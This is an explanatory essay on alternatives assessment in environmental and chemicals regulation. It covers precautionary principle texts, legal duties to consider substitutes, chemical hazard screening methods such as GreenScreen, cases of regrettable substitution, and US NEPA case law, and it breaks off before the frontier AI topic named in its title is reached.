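# Alternatives assessment in precautionary regulation, and what it would mean for frontier AI releases

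## What is an alternatives assessment, and how does precaution lead to it?

An alternatives assessment is a structured comparison of different ways to serve a purpose, done to find a less harmful one. Governments use it mainly in environmental and chemicals law. A 1969 US statute required federal agencies to describe alternatives to their own major projects. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, later made considering substitutes part of the procedure for authorizing the most dangerous substances.

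When a factory cleans grease off metal parts with a toxic solvent, a regulator can ask whether the solvent is safe enough at the concentration workers breathe. The regulator can also ask whether the factory needs the solvent at all. The first question leads to an exposure limit and perhaps better ventilation. The second may lead the factory to clean with hot water and detergent, switch to a machining process that leaves no grease, or find that the parts don't need to be clean for the next production step.

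Hazard is a thing's capacity to do harm, however much contact people have with it. A toxic solvent is just as toxic in a sealed drum. Exposure is the amount of contact that people or the environment have with the hazard. A risk assessment combines the two to estimate how likely and how severe the harm from one given option is. An alternatives assessment needs the same kinds of information, but uses it to compare several options. The most obvious alternative is another solvent, but the options should also include redesigning the product or process and doing without.

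An alternatives assessment usually also includes the option of not going ahead, called the no-action option, and considers its consequences. The Espoo Convention, a treaty on projects whose effects cross borders, lists a "no-action alternative" beside other locations and other technologies, as quoted by Avosetta, a group of European environmental lawyers. Taking no action is rarely harmless. For example, if a factory stops cleaning its parts, some of them may fail in use.

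### Three statements of precaution

Under the precautionary principle, lack of scientific certainty about serious harm is not a reason to postpone preventive action. Only some versions of the principle include a duty to look for alternatives.

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, states may not cite the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Neither Principle 15 nor Principle 17, which covers environmental impact assessment, mentions alternatives. Gerhard Loibl traces Principle 15 to the 1990 Bergen ministerial declaration, which has nearly the same sentence without the word "cost-effective", in the conference volume *The Role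 of Precaution in Chemicals Policy*, edited by Freytag, Jakl and colleagues.

The term "cost-effective" in Principle 15 could be read as calling for a comparison of ways to prevent the damage, since a measure is cost-effective only relative to other measures. That comparison would still take the damaging activity as given. A state could satisfy Principle 15 by ordering a filter for a plant's chimney without asking whether anyone needed the plant.

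A duty to examine alternatives appears six years after Rio. In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, at the invitation of the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) and its partners. Their statement, printed in full in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), is broader than Rio in almost every respect. It does not require the threat to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. It places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, and it requires the process of applying the principle to include an examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action". SEHN's accompanying text explains the burden of proof as a duty to vouch that the activity is harmless. The statement does not specify who has to show that no better alternative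 exists.

Three years later, *The Precautionary Principle in Environmental Science* (Kriebel, Tickner and colleagues, 2001) gave the principle four components: preventive action under uncertainty, a burden of proof on the proponent, exploration of "a wide range of alternatives to possibly harmful actions", and more public participation. The paper credits this list to the Wingspread statement, which contains all four ideas but does not present them as a list. A list with the same four elements does appear in a summary from March 1998, SEHN's *The Precautionary Principle* (1998). The 2001 list changes Wingspread's "the full range" of alternatives to "a wide range" and omits the no-action option. An assessor who compares five solvents and never considers leaving the part uncleaned could claim to have met the 2001 wording, but not Wingspread's.

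These texts do not carry equal weight. Governments adopted the Rio Declaration, whereas the Wingspread statement records the agreement of a meeting convened by advocates of precaution. Joel Tickner and Ted Schettler, two co-authors of the 2001 paper, had been at Wingspread. Mary O'Brien and Nicholas Ashford, the two writers who did the most to argue for comparing options, had been there too. The apparent convergence therefore largely reflects the views of one circle of people. Alternatives assessment can fairly be called part of precaution as this circle understands it, but not as governments agreed to it at Rio.

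An argument still leads from the narrower principle to the broader one, and Kriebel and colleagues give most of it. By convention, a scientific study allows a 5% chance of reporting an effect that does not exist, and often a 20% chance of missing one that does. A regulator who waits for a statistically significant result is therefore biased towards missing harm. A precautionary regulator does not wait, but precaution supplies no estimate of the risk to act on. Comparing options can help, because a regulator can sometimes know that one option is worse than another without knowing how bad either is. Kriebel and colleagues ask, "If a clearly safer alternative exists, why accept even a small, highly uncertain risk?"

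Their example is a Danish decision on soft plastic toys. Makers of toys for small children to suck and chew softened the plastic with phthalates, a family of chemicals of which several had damaged reproduction in animals. The evidence of harm to people was weak, and producers pointed to 40 years of use without apparent ill effects. The Danish environment agency did not try to settle the size of the risk. It reasoned that children had contact with the chemicals, that the animal data gave grounds for concern, that children are especially susceptible to many toxic substances, that alternatives existed, and that the product served no necessary function. On those grounds it concluded that the plasticizer should not be in toys. (Kriebel and colleagues cite a personal communication for this reasoning, so it is an account of the agency's logic and not a quotation from its decision.)

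The argument works only if the alternative is "clearly safer", which can be hard to establish. The chairs of a 2001 conference in Vienna, whose conclusions Freytag and colleagues print, observed that uncertainty can justify phasing out a substance but also hamper its replacement, because the properties of the substitutes "are often even less well documented". A regulator who ignores this risks regrettable substitution, which means replacing a harmful option with one that proves as harmful or worse. The chairs proposed requiring adequate data on every chemical before it reaches the market.

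Giving up a product without replacing it avoids the risks of an undocumented substitute, but going without can have its own consequences. The pesticide policy that the Los Angeles school district adopted around 2000, another of Kriebel and colleagues' cases, allows for this option. Staff must consider nonchemical methods before any pesticide and choose the least harmful method that will work. The policy has no list of banned substances, and staff can still use a toxic product if it proves necessary and irreplaceable. They must also consider what the pesticide is for. A spray that keeps the grounds looking tidy may matter less than one used for hygiene, so the school can more readily give it up even if nothing replaces it.

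### Why the risk of one option can be the wrong question

Epidemiologists call an accurate answer to the wrong problem a Type III error. Kriebel and colleagues illustrate it with residents who worry about a nearby power plant's effects on their health. The scientist they consult turns the worry into a measurable question, such as whether the plant's emissions exceed current standards. The answer may be correct and still leave the residents dissatisfied. O'Brien and Ashford both thought risk assessment goes wrong in roughly this way, but for different reasons.

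According to the publisher's synopsis carried by Blackwell's, *Making Better Environmental Decisions* (2000), by the environmental consultant O'Brien, objects to asking how much of a hazardous activity is safe. In her view, that amounts to asking how much damage the environment can tolerate. She would instead ask how society can reach its goals while avoiding or minimizing damage. Her moral premise is that damaging health or the environment is unacceptable if there are reasonable alternatives. If so, a risk assessment alone can never settle whether an activity is acceptable, because even a very small estimated harm is unacceptable if there is a reasonable way to avoid it, and studying the harm more closely can't show whether there is.

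According to Gros's review, *Making Better Environmental Decisions* finds that risk assessments of industrial processes often leave out cleaner options that already exist, and that these options are rarely adopted without active public support. Gros admired the book's attack on risk assessment, but he called its last part, on how institutions might shift to alternatives assessment, "rather dubious".

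A democratic argument often goes with the moral one. Rachel's *Making Good Decisions*, an issue of an environmental newsletter, objects that risk assessment is a mathematical technique and so shuts most people out of the decision. It recommends replacing risk assessment with an examination of all reasonable alternatives, on the model of the 1969 statute. A layperson can propose an option that the experts overlooked, but the argument is less convincing than it looks because a comparison of six solvents by toxicity, flammability and persistence is no easier to follow than a risk assessment of one.

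The moral argument also has limits. When each option does a different kind of damage, someone has to estimate how much. O'Brien's subtitle is *An Alternative to Risk Assessment*, but her premise supports a more modest conclusion, that risk estimates should inform a choice among options rather than replace it. The premise also depends on what counts as "reasonable". If an alternative stops being reasonable once it costs 5% more, the premise rules out very little.

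Ashford, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out what he called technology options analysis in a 1994 chapter, "An innovation-based strategy for the environment", in a volume on whether the United States should set its environmental priorities by ranking risks. He rejected the premise that regulation must strike a balance between environmental protection and industrial growth. He argued that this balance looks unavoidable because analysts hold technology constant. A new process may cost more than the old one at today's standard but meet a stricter standard at lower cost.

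In an invented example, the solvent process meets the present exposure limit at $10 a part and could meet a limit ten times stricter at $40. A different process would cost $14 a part at either limit. A regulator who studies only the solvent finds that the stricter limit costs an extra $30 a part, and may well decide that present exposures are tolerable. A regulator who also considers the other process finds that the extra cost is $4. The sensible decision is different, even though the solvent's hazard and the workers' exposure to it are the same in both analyses.

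So O'Brien's case is strongest where a cleaner option already exists and nobody has looked at it, and a lawmaker who follows it would require people to search. Ashford's case extends to options that nobody has built yet. A lawmaker who follows it would have to require people, or at least push them, to invent those options, and the case depends on an empirical bet that regulation can lead them to do so.

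### What a legal duty can demand

In *Substitution*, Gerd Winter (2018) classifies the legal forms that such requirements take. Under environmental law, he writes, the authorities traditionally set thresholds for harm and had to accept whatever a plant's operator chose to do within them. A duty to consider alternatives lets the authorities examine those choices as well.

Winter first separates existing activities from planned ones. Lawyers commonly use "substitution" to mean replacing an existing harmful activity with a more benign one, which Winter calls retrospective substitution. They commonly use "alternatives assessment" to mean checking a planned activity against less harmful options before approval, which he calls prospective substitution. The comparison is much the same in both cases, but the politics differ. Kriebel and colleagues' example of the ban on mobile phones aboard aircraft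 illustrates the difference well. A study that the US aviation regulator commissioned in 1999 found no evidence that consumer electronics interfere with an aircraft's systems. The regulator kept the ban because it had no strong evidence of safety either, and because seat-back telephones gave passengers another way to call. If passengers had already been using their phones for years when the first doubts arose, a ban would have imposed a measurable loss, and the regulator would probably have felt obliged to weigh that loss against a risk that nobody could estimate with confidence.

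Winter also distinguishes weak duties from strong ones. A weak duty requires operators only to consider other options, while a strong duty requires them to develop other options and is backed by means of enforcement. Winter classifies a rule as weak if it lets the authorities prohibit an activity only when a safer option is available, because the harmful activity then continues until someone produces a substitute, and the operator has little reason to produce one. This objection does not apply to a law that allows refusal either because a safer alternative exists or because the risk is unacceptable.

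Winter's own remedy is to keep a harmful activity prohibited even when no alternative exists yet, because he argues that prohibition normally sets off the search for one. Ashford makes the same assumption. Winter supports it here with the proverb that necessity is the mother of invention, but gives no data.

Even a strong duty can have no effect if the operator defines the purpose narrowly enough. Winter's example is a German plan to deepen the river Weser so larger ships can reach Bremerhaven and the ports upstream. Dredging is the only option if the purpose is to bring large ships to those ports, but if the purpose is to strengthen the region's ports and employment, the deep-water harbour at nearby Wilhelmshaven could take the large ships and work with the other ports. German courts generally define the purpose narrowly. Winter accepts that such choices belong in a higher-level plan, but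 points out that Germany has no such plan for its ports, so the project review is the only place to compare the options.

Winter also describes a modest and an ambitious form of alternatives assessment. In the modest form, the assessor takes the objective as given, picks the least harmful option that roughly achieves it, and lets the original plan go ahead if there is no viable alternative. In the ambitious form, the operator must also justify the objective. If even the least harmful option does significant damage, the authority weighs that damage against the benefit, and only a public interest can justify severe damage. Winter would not allow this weighing where the harm is serious and irreparable.

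Winter illustrates the weighing with a highway. A route through a valuable habitat scores −3 for environmental harm and +2 for social and economic benefit, a total of −1. A route around the habitat is slower and costs more to build, but it comes out ahead because it scores −1 and +1, a total of 0. His table omits the option of building nothing. If that option scores zero on both counts, it ties with the detour, and the case for building either route depends on what would happen to the traffic, and to the places it now runs through, without a new highway.

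## How is an alternatives assessment carried out?

Winter's highway example starts with the scores already filled in. In a real assessment, most of the work is deciding which options to compare and finding evidence for their scores. Some of the most detailed procedures for this come from chemicals policy, including *A Framework to Guide Selection of Chemical Alternatives* (2014) from the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body. A Council committee studied ten existing frameworks and tools and arranged their common elements into 13 steps.

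The OECD's *Guidance on Key Considerations for the Identification and Selection of Safer Chemical Alternatives* (2021) says that an alternatives assessment generally starts after someone has decided to replace a chemical. That may be why chemicals assessors spend less time on the no-action option than the Wingspread statement would require.

*Alternatives Assessment Frameworks* (Jacobs, Malloy and colleagues, 2015) compared how 20 frameworks published between 1990 and 2014 handled six components: hazard, exposure, life-cycle impacts, technical feasibility, economic feasibility and decision making. The frameworks agreed on the general steps but much less on methods, and most were flexible guides with no binding protocol. Two of the 20 came from the reviewers' own research centres, but this matters little here because the review mostly records what each framework contains and does not rank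 them.

### Stating the function

The assessor first establishes what the chemical does in the product or process and how well a replacement must do the same job. The National Research Council's committee points out that if the chemical isn't needed, a firm can remove it without a formal assessment.

A chemical can serve different functions in different uses. Formaldehyde glues building products together, preserves tissue samples in medical laboratories and thickens nail polish, so there is no single alternative to it. *Advancing Safer Alternatives Through Functional Substitution*, by Tickner, Schifano and colleagues, gives this example and proposes starting chemicals policy from functions rather than individual chemicals.

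They describe three levels at which someone can replace a harmful chemical. At the level of chemical function, the assessor looks for another substance with the same useful property. At the level of end use, the assessor looks for another way to make the product or process work, perhaps with a different material. At the broadest level, function as a service, the assessor asks what result the user wants and whether the user needs it at all. The table applies the levels to the solvent example and to shop receipts. Many shops print receipts on thermal paper, which contains a dye and a developer, a chemical that makes the dye show its colour.

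| Level | Cleaning metal parts | Giving a customer a receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical function | Use another solvent | Use another developer in the paper |
| End use | Clean with water and detergent, or with ultrasound | Print on paper that needs no developer |
| Service | Cut the metal in a way that leaves no grease to remove | Send the receipt by email |

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Institute, which helps firms cut their use of toxic chemicals, explored all the non-solvent options in the metal-cleaning column. The end-use option for receipts comes from Zhenova's blog post *How do you substitute a chemical or material?* The boundaries between the levels aren't always sharp, as Tickner and colleagues admit, but considering each level stops an assessor from looking only for another solvent.

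A chemical's useful property often comes from its structure, so a chemist who is no longer allowed to use one substance will naturally look for another with a similar structure. A product designer doing the search may want a drop-in replacement, one that works in the existing equipment with no other changes. ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, warns that drop-in replacements with similar structures are "not always much safer".

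A broad definition of function makes alternatives harder to compare. If a factory changes solvents, workers will probably use the new one as they used the old, so their exposure is fairly easy to predict. If it changes its cutting method, the assessor has to compare machines, energy use and materials as well as toxicity. Tickner and colleagues accept that the comparison becomes more complex as the number of options grows.

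Official methods deal best with the narrowest level, replacing one chemical with another. The OECD recommends functional substitution in any assessment but wrote its criteria mainly for chemical swaps. The National Research Council's committee also concentrated on chemicals, as its terms of reference required. A firm that considers the broader levels therefore has less guidance on how to compare the alternatives it finds.

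The level at which the function is defined limits which alternatives are considered, much as the choice of purpose does in the Weser case. If the function is to dissolve grease, for example, the only options are solvents.

### Setting the scope and listing options

Before gathering evidence, the assessor has to record what will count as "safer". The National Research Council's committee declined to settle this, reasoning that it depends on context and value judgments, but it did set a minimum. An alternative should be better than the original chemical, or at least no worse, in the respect that prompted the assessment, and it should do less harm overall to health and the environment. The committee acknowledged that someone who insists on improvement in the original respect may reject an option that is only slightly better there but much better everywhere else.

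The scope also determines which chemicals can appear on the list of alternatives. The committee's example is pentabromodiphenyl ether, a flame retardant. The related chemical decabromodiphenyl ether is a possible alternative if the concern is that one substance, but it is excluded from the start if the concern is the whole family of polybrominated diphenyl ethers. The same volume uses decabromodiphenyl ether in a separate case study, so an assessor who defines the problem one substance at a time may later have to replace the chosen alternative as well.

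At the broadest level, Tickner and colleagues treat fire safety as the service that flame retardants provide. A furniture maker might provide it instead with a barrier material or an inherently fire-resistant fabric, and more smoke detectors could provide some of it. Whether baby products and toys need flame retardants at all is still debated, but rigid flammability standards may prevent manufacturers from even considering leaving them out.

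People outside the assessment team can help at this stage. In the OECD's example of a firm that wants a safer solvent for its cleaning products, production workers and the research department may know which options are practical, while suppliers, purchasers and independent scientists may know of problems with a proposed substitute. The OECD sets a low minimum for such input, which informal conversations and attending conferences can meet. It also warns that narrowing the scope makes an assessment quicker but more likely to miss a trade-off.

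A long list of options may need trimming before anyone studies it in detail. The National Research Council's committee warns that a pessimistic guess about performance can eliminate an option that further development would have made workable, and that a gap in the data is a poor reason to drop a promising option if someone could fill it later. The assessor should record every option dropped and why.

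If no usable option remains, the committee sends the problem to research and development, as it does at two later points in the procedure. The record of why each option failed then serves as a design brief. This is a weaker version of what Ashford wanted, because a technical framework can only suggest that firms try to invent something better.

### Screening by hazard

Chemists can establish a substance's basic physical and chemical properties quickly and cheaply, so the committee puts them first. Flammability is a hazard in itself. Other properties, such as how readily a substance evaporates or whether it dissolves in water, indicate where it will go. The assessor then examines toxicity in people and wildlife.

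The OECD recommends a quick check against official lists of dangerous substances, such as the list of carcinogens from the World Health Organization's cancer agency. A substance on one of these lists should generally not count as a safer alternative. But a substance may be missing from the lists only because no official body has examined it.

For the substances that pass, the assessor rates each type of harm, called an endpoint, as low, moderate or high. Most methods take their thresholds from the Globally Harmonized System, the United Nations scheme for classifying chemical hazards. The OECD's minimum set has ten endpoints. Five concern human health: cancer, genetic mutation, reproductive harm, acute poisoning and organ damage from repeated exposure. Four concern the environment, and the last is flammability. Nervous system damage and hormone disruption are among the optional endpoints.

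Practice varied a good deal before the OECD guidance. Jacobs and colleagues found that no endpoint appeared in all 20 frameworks. Cancer and reproductive toxicity each appeared in 18, flammability in 14, and environmental persistence in 13. Few frameworks covered workplace hazards such as noise, although replacing a toxic solvent with a machine could well expose workers to it.

Missing data are a bigger problem than inconsistent lists. Jacobs and colleagues report that the US National Toxicology Program had run its two-year cancer tests on only about 600 of the tens of thousands of chemicals in commercial use. If an assessor leaves the untested endpoints blank and compares only the known hazards, the less studied chemical tends to look safer.

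GreenScreen, a method from the US organization Clean Production Action, deals with missing data explicitly. It grew out of a US Environmental Protection Agency method that listed each chemical's hazard ratings in a table. The agency's method intentionally did not indicate which alternatives were preferable, so firms still had to interpret the ratings together (Rossi 2009). GreenScreen uses the ratings to assign each chemical one of four benchmarks, from Benchmark-1 for the chemicals of greatest concern to Benchmark-4 for the safest.

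Clean Production Action's *GreenScreen for Safer Chemicals Hazard Assessment Guidance* (2026) sets out the procedure. The assessor searches the scientific literature and a required set of hazard lists. If there are no measurements for an endpoint, the assessor looks for measurements on a similar chemical, and then for estimates from a computer model. The assessor rates each endpoint and records high or low confidence in the rating, or marks a data gap if there is too little evidence to rate it. The procedure also covers substances that the chemical turns into in the environment, if they are likely to form and last long enough for something to encounter them.

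A set of rules converts the ratings into a preliminary benchmark. The rules use particular ratings and combinations of ratings rather than an average, so a known carcinogen stays in the lowest category, Benchmark-1, even if it is non-flammable and harmless to fish. Under Clean Production Action's *GreenScreen Benchmark data requirements* (2018), a chemical can receive Benchmark-1 with data on as few as one endpoint.

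The assessor then checks whether the data gaps are small enough for the preliminary benchmark to stand. Jacobs and colleagues note that gaps often lower the final score. A chemical with too little data for any of the four benchmarks gets a "U". One bad result can therefore give a chemical the lowest score, but a good score requires evidence across many endpoints. The current version, from April 2026, has 20 endpoints. The two newest cover ozone depletion and global warming. Assessors report them, but for now they don't affect the benchmark.

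This treatment of missing data suits a precautionary regulator, and it partly answers the Vienna conference chairs' worry that substitutes are often less well documented than the substances they replace. But a thoroughly tested chemical of middling safety can outscore a new one that is safer, and the new one's maker may be a small firm that can't afford the tests. The score also covers only hazard, so a Benchmark-3 chemical that workers breathe all day could do more harm than a Benchmark-2 chemical in a sealed machine.

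### Comparing exposure and life-cycle effects

Some frameworks deliberately skip a separate exposure assessment. They assume that workers will use the new chemical in the same way and the same amounts as the old one, so exposure stays roughly constant and a lower hazard means a lower risk. This assumption is often reasonable for a drop-in replacement, but it fails if the new chemical evaporates faster or passes more easily through skin, or if workers need twice as much of it.

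The National Research Council's committee asks the assessor to judge whether exposure to each alternative would be higher than, lower than or about the same as exposure to the original. Physical properties and existing exposure models are usually enough for this, and a fuller study is worthwhile mainly when exposure looks likely to rise. Lower exposure can count in an alternative's favour. The committee gives the example of replacing a toxic chemical that breaks down slowly with one that is somewhat toxic to aquatic life but breaks down quickly.

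Eighteen of the 20 frameworks that Jacobs and colleagues reviewed addressed exposure in some way, but only seven made it a separate step, and most relied on indirect signs such as solubility or the volume in commerce. They also found that several American frameworks rate hazard first and pass only the less hazardous options on to later stages, while European ones generally consider hazard and exposure together and may include numerical estimates of risk.

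A broader substitution changes the pattern of exposure, so the shortcut does not work. A factory that replaces a solvent with detergent and water no longer exposes its workers to solvent vapour, but it now produces wastewater, which may put people or animals downstream at risk.

Life-cycle analysis extends the comparison beyond the place where someone uses the chemical, to avoid choosing an option that is cleaner in the factory only because the harm occurs at the mine or the waste dump. In the rougher version, called life-cycle thinking, the assessor looks for stages where the options might differ substantially. A full life-cycle assessment measures energy, water, emissions and other standard quantities from raw material to disposal. Eighteen frameworks considered life-cycle effects, but only four referred to the standard tools for a full assessment.

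A full life-cycle assessment is slow and expensive, and it is weak where a chemicals assessor most needs help, because many substances have no toxicity data and there are few measurements of what products release during use. The National Research Council's committee therefore uses life-cycle thinking to decide whether a full assessment is worth doing. Its list of things to look for extends to child labour and armed conflict, though the committee concedes that few assessments cover these in practice.

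### Testing performance and cost

An alternative that doesn't work or that nobody can afford will not replace anything. Jacobs and colleagues reviewed only frameworks that considered both cost and technical feasibility. Yet the National Research Council's committee made both assessments optional, and the OECD guidance sets no criteria for either.

A regulator or group of firms carrying out an assessment may not know enough about any one factory to judge whether an alternative will work there or what it will cost. The committee therefore lets the assessor leave performance and cost to the firms that will use the results. This keeps the safety comparison independent of cost, but it also means that the party with the most to lose from a change supplies the evidence on whether the change is feasible. That evidence can be decisive under laws that let a regulator refuse approval only if a "suitable"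 alternative exists.

Some frameworks assume an alternative is probably feasible if another firm already sells or uses it for a similar purpose. Otherwise, assessors consult suppliers and published studies, or run a pilot. Of the 20 frameworks, 17 counted manufacturing costs such as equipment and materials, 11 counted the cost of complying with regulations, and only seven counted liability for accidents and injuries. Leaving out compliance and liability favours the hazardous option, because a safer process can save a firm money on ventilation, protective equipment and compensation claims.

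Ashford complained that analysts hold technology constant. The review by Jacobs and colleagues largely supports his complaint, finding that most frameworks treat the alternatives as static. They name one notable exception, a framework from the Interstate Chemicals Clearinghouse, an association of US state agencies. Under this framework, the assessor can ask whether a purchasing contract, recycling or a change to the product could lower the cost of a safer option that at first looks too expensive.

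### Choosing between the options

By this point the assessor has a table of options and ratings, and usually no option is best in every column. Jacobs and colleagues describe two basic ways to decide, which assessors can combine.

In a sequential decision, the assessor takes one criterion at a time and drops any option that fails it. In a simultaneous decision, the assessor considers several criteria together, so that a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. In a mixed decision, the assessor might remove the most hazardous options first and then weigh the rest. The weighing can rely on written judgment or a formula. The simplest formula is a weighted score, in which the assessor multiplies each rating by the importance of its criterion and adds up the results.

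Suppose a factory that cleans parts with trichloroethylene is considering switching to water-based cleaning or to another solvent, n-propyl bromide. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1. Higher is always better, so a high hazard score means a less hazardous option.

| Option | Hazard | Exposure | Performance | Cost | Total with equal weights | Total with production weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
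| Trichloroethylene | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| n-Propyl bromide | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Water-based cleaning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

With equal weights, each criterion counts for a quarter of the total, and water-based cleaning wins easily. A production manager might instead give weights of 0.1 each to hazard and exposure, 0.5 to performance and 0.3 to cost. Water-based cleaning then scores 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.62 and comes last, while trichloroethylene, the chemical the factory set out to replace, comes first.

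A hazard cut-off does not necessarily solve this. If every option must score at least 0.2 on hazard, trichloroethylene is excluded. But n-propyl bromide, the second most hazardous option, then wins by 0.72 to 0.62 under the production manager's weights. Only a cut-off above 0.3 would leave water-based cleaning as the sole candidate.

The National Research Council's minimum standard wouldn't prevent this result either. On these scores, n-propyl bromide is less hazardous than trichloroethylene and no worse on exposure, so it qualifies as safer. Because trichloroethylene is very hazardous, an option can meet this standard and still be hazardous itself, and an assessor who stops at the first one that qualifies may overlook a much better one.

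The production manager gave hazard and exposure together a fifth of the total weight. If their share rises to a little over a third, water-based cleaning ranks above both solvents, assuming that hazard and exposure have equal weight and that performance and cost keep their ratio of five to three.

The order in which criteria are applied can matter as much as their weights. If each criterion has a fixed pass mark, the same options survive whichever criterion comes first. But if the assessor picks the best option on the most important criterion and uses the next criterion only to break ties, the order can determine which option wins. With the scores in the table, any of the three options can win. Putting hazard first selects water-based cleaning, and putting cost first selects trichloroethylene. Putting performance first produces a tie between the two solvents, which hazard then breaks in favour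 of n-propyl bromide.

Someone who has seen the scores can therefore choose the weights or the order that produces a preferred result. The National Research Council's committee wants decision rules recorded at the scoping stage, before the technical work begins. An assessor can also report how much the weights would have to change for a different alternative to rank first, as in the calculation above, so that readers with different priorities can judge the result.

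Many frameworks give little guidance on decision approaches or weights. Of the 20 that Jacobs and colleagues reviewed, seven specified no decision approach, six used a mixed approach, four a simultaneous one and one a purely sequential one, while two offered a choice. Nine did not mention weights. The invented table shows that different methods can produce different winners, but at the time of the review nobody had compared the frameworks' outcomes to see how often this happens.

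### After the switch

The last stage is to carry out the change and watch for unexpected effects. In the National Research Council's framework, the assessor attaches monitoring requirements to each acceptable alternative before anyone adopts it. Monitoring matters because a careful comparison can still miss a hazard that nobody has studied, and the history of n-propyl bromide suggests how that can happen.

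In the late 1990s, firms increasingly adopted n-propyl bromide, also called 1-bromopropane, as a drop-in replacement for trichloroethylene and for methylene chloride, another suspected carcinogen. Jacobs and colleagues report that case studies of severe damage to workers' nervous systems began to appear within months. The US National Toxicology Program later classified the substance as "anticipated to be a human carcinogen". The case studies were enough to show that the replacement had a serious hazard of its own, though they couldn't show what share of exposed workers fell ill.

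An alternatives assessment that relied on official carcinogen lists would probably have missed the cancer hazard, because the classification came after firms had switched. A hazard assessment would have caught the nerve damage only if it covered neurotoxicity and someone had done the tests. The OECD's 2021 minimum set of endpoints leaves neurotoxicity optional, though it requires a check on organ damage from repeated exposure, which might reveal the problem. If there were no tests, a method like GreenScreen would at least have recorded a data gap, where other methods might have recorded nothing.

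The function step offered a better chance because it did not depend on knowing anything about n-propyl bromide. Tickner and colleagues report that firms facing restrictions on chlorinated solvents looked for chemicals that worked as well at a similar cost, and that many of the replacements proved similarly toxic. A firm that asked how to get grease off metal would have had water-based cleaning on its list from the start. The firm might still have rejected that option, as it would using the production manager's weights, but it would have had to compare it with n-propyl bromide.

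Monitoring could have limited the damage because the illness appeared quickly. Monitoring is a much weaker safeguard against cancer, which can take decades to develop. By then, a whole industry may have adopted the substitute.

The replacement of bisphenol A (BPA) in thermal paper is a better-known case, but Tickner and colleagues give more indirect evidence for it. BPA is a developer, which means it passes protons to the dye, making the dye change shape and show its colour. It can also mimic the hormone oestrogen. Bisphenol S (BPS) has a similar structure and can do the same job in the paper. Tickner and colleagues argue that this similarity also makes BPS likely to behave like BPA in the body, and that its oestrogenic activity "may be of comparable potency". This is a reason to expect harm from BPS, but it does not show that people who handled receipts made with BPS became ill.

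The warning came from BPS's structure, so a hazard assessment could have picked it up without waiting for studies of BPS itself. Under GreenScreen, assessors are meant to use data from a similar chemical where measurements are missing, and BPA is the obvious choice. Even for the narrowest search, Tickner and colleagues suggest a better framing, which is to look for a developer that can supply protons but is unlikely to act like oestrogen.

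The OECD's minimum criteria alone might not have been enough, because they make checking for hormone disruption optional. A firm could complete all ten required endpoints and approve BPS without examining the property that had made BPA a concern. The National Research Council's rule prevents this, provided the firm recorded at the start that hormonal activity was the reason for replacing BPA.

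## What does the law require when alternatives must be studied but need not be chosen?

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires a federal agency to compare its proposal with other options and publish the results. The agency may then carry out the proposal even if the comparison shows that another option would do less harm. In Winter's classification, this is a weak duty. Many other countries and the EU later adopted the model.

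### When an agency has to compare options

NEPA binds federal agencies, not private firms, but it covers much private activity because a mine, pipeline or airport often needs a federal permit or federal money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), over 100,000 federal actions a year are subject to the statute. Congress has exempted some actions. The statute also doesn't apply where an agency has no discretion, since an agency that must issue a permit has no alternatives to choose between.

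An agency must write an environmental impact statement, the full public comparison, if it proposes a major federal action with a reasonably foreseeable significant effect on the environment. Most actions do not require one. If an action falls in a category that normally has no significant effects, the agency can rely on a "categorical exclusion" and write nothing further. If the agency is unsure whether the effects would be significant, it prepares a shorter environmental assessment, which often ends in a finding of no significant impact. An agency can also avoid the full statement by committing to measures that would keep the harm from being significant.

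The agency therefore estimates the harm from its own proposal first, and how thoroughly it must compare the proposal with alternatives depends on that estimate. O'Brien's objection to risk assessment applies here too, because a proposal with modest effects may not get a full comparison even if a much cleaner option exists.

### Why the agency may choose a more harmful option

The leading case on what an agency may do with a finished environmental impact statement is the Supreme Court's decision in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). In 1978 a developer applied for a permit to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a 6,000-foot mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The facts below come from the Court's opinion.

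The US Forest Service compared five levels of development, from no action to a resort with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers at a time. It predicted that development would eliminate pine martens and nesting goshawks from the area. State wildlife officials warned that the valley's herd of migratory deer could shrink by more than half, while the Forest Service estimated a possible 15% loss. The Forest Service reported both views, then decided to issue a permit for the second-largest option, with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers.

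The no-action option in this statement assumed that landowners would go on building nearby. Unless someone took countermeasures, the extra cars, fireplaces and wood stoves would push air quality below state standards even without a resort. Each larger resort would make the air worse. By including no action, the Forest Service let readers separate the pollution the permit would add from the pollution expected without it.

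Opponents of the resort won in the court of appeals, which read NEPA as requiring the Forest Service to develop measures to protect the valley's air before it granted the permit. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision, holding that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Under this reasoning, the Forest Service could have chosen even the largest resort if it had described the consequences adequately and no other law prohibited it. Behimer and Courchesne report in *NEPA Without CEQ* that no challenger has ever used NEPA to overturn the substance of an agency's decision.

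The Supreme Court still expected the statements to have some influence. An agency that must study a project's effects is less likely to discover them only after it has committed its money, and a published statement gives critics something to respond to. This is a prediction about how officials behave under scrutiny, but a court can only check that the agency did the study.

### What the statement must say about alternatives

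The 1969 text required a statement on "alternatives to the proposed action" but did not specify which ones or how many, so the courts set limits. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the alternatives must be limited by feasibility, and that an agency need not discuss every option "conceivable by the mind of man".

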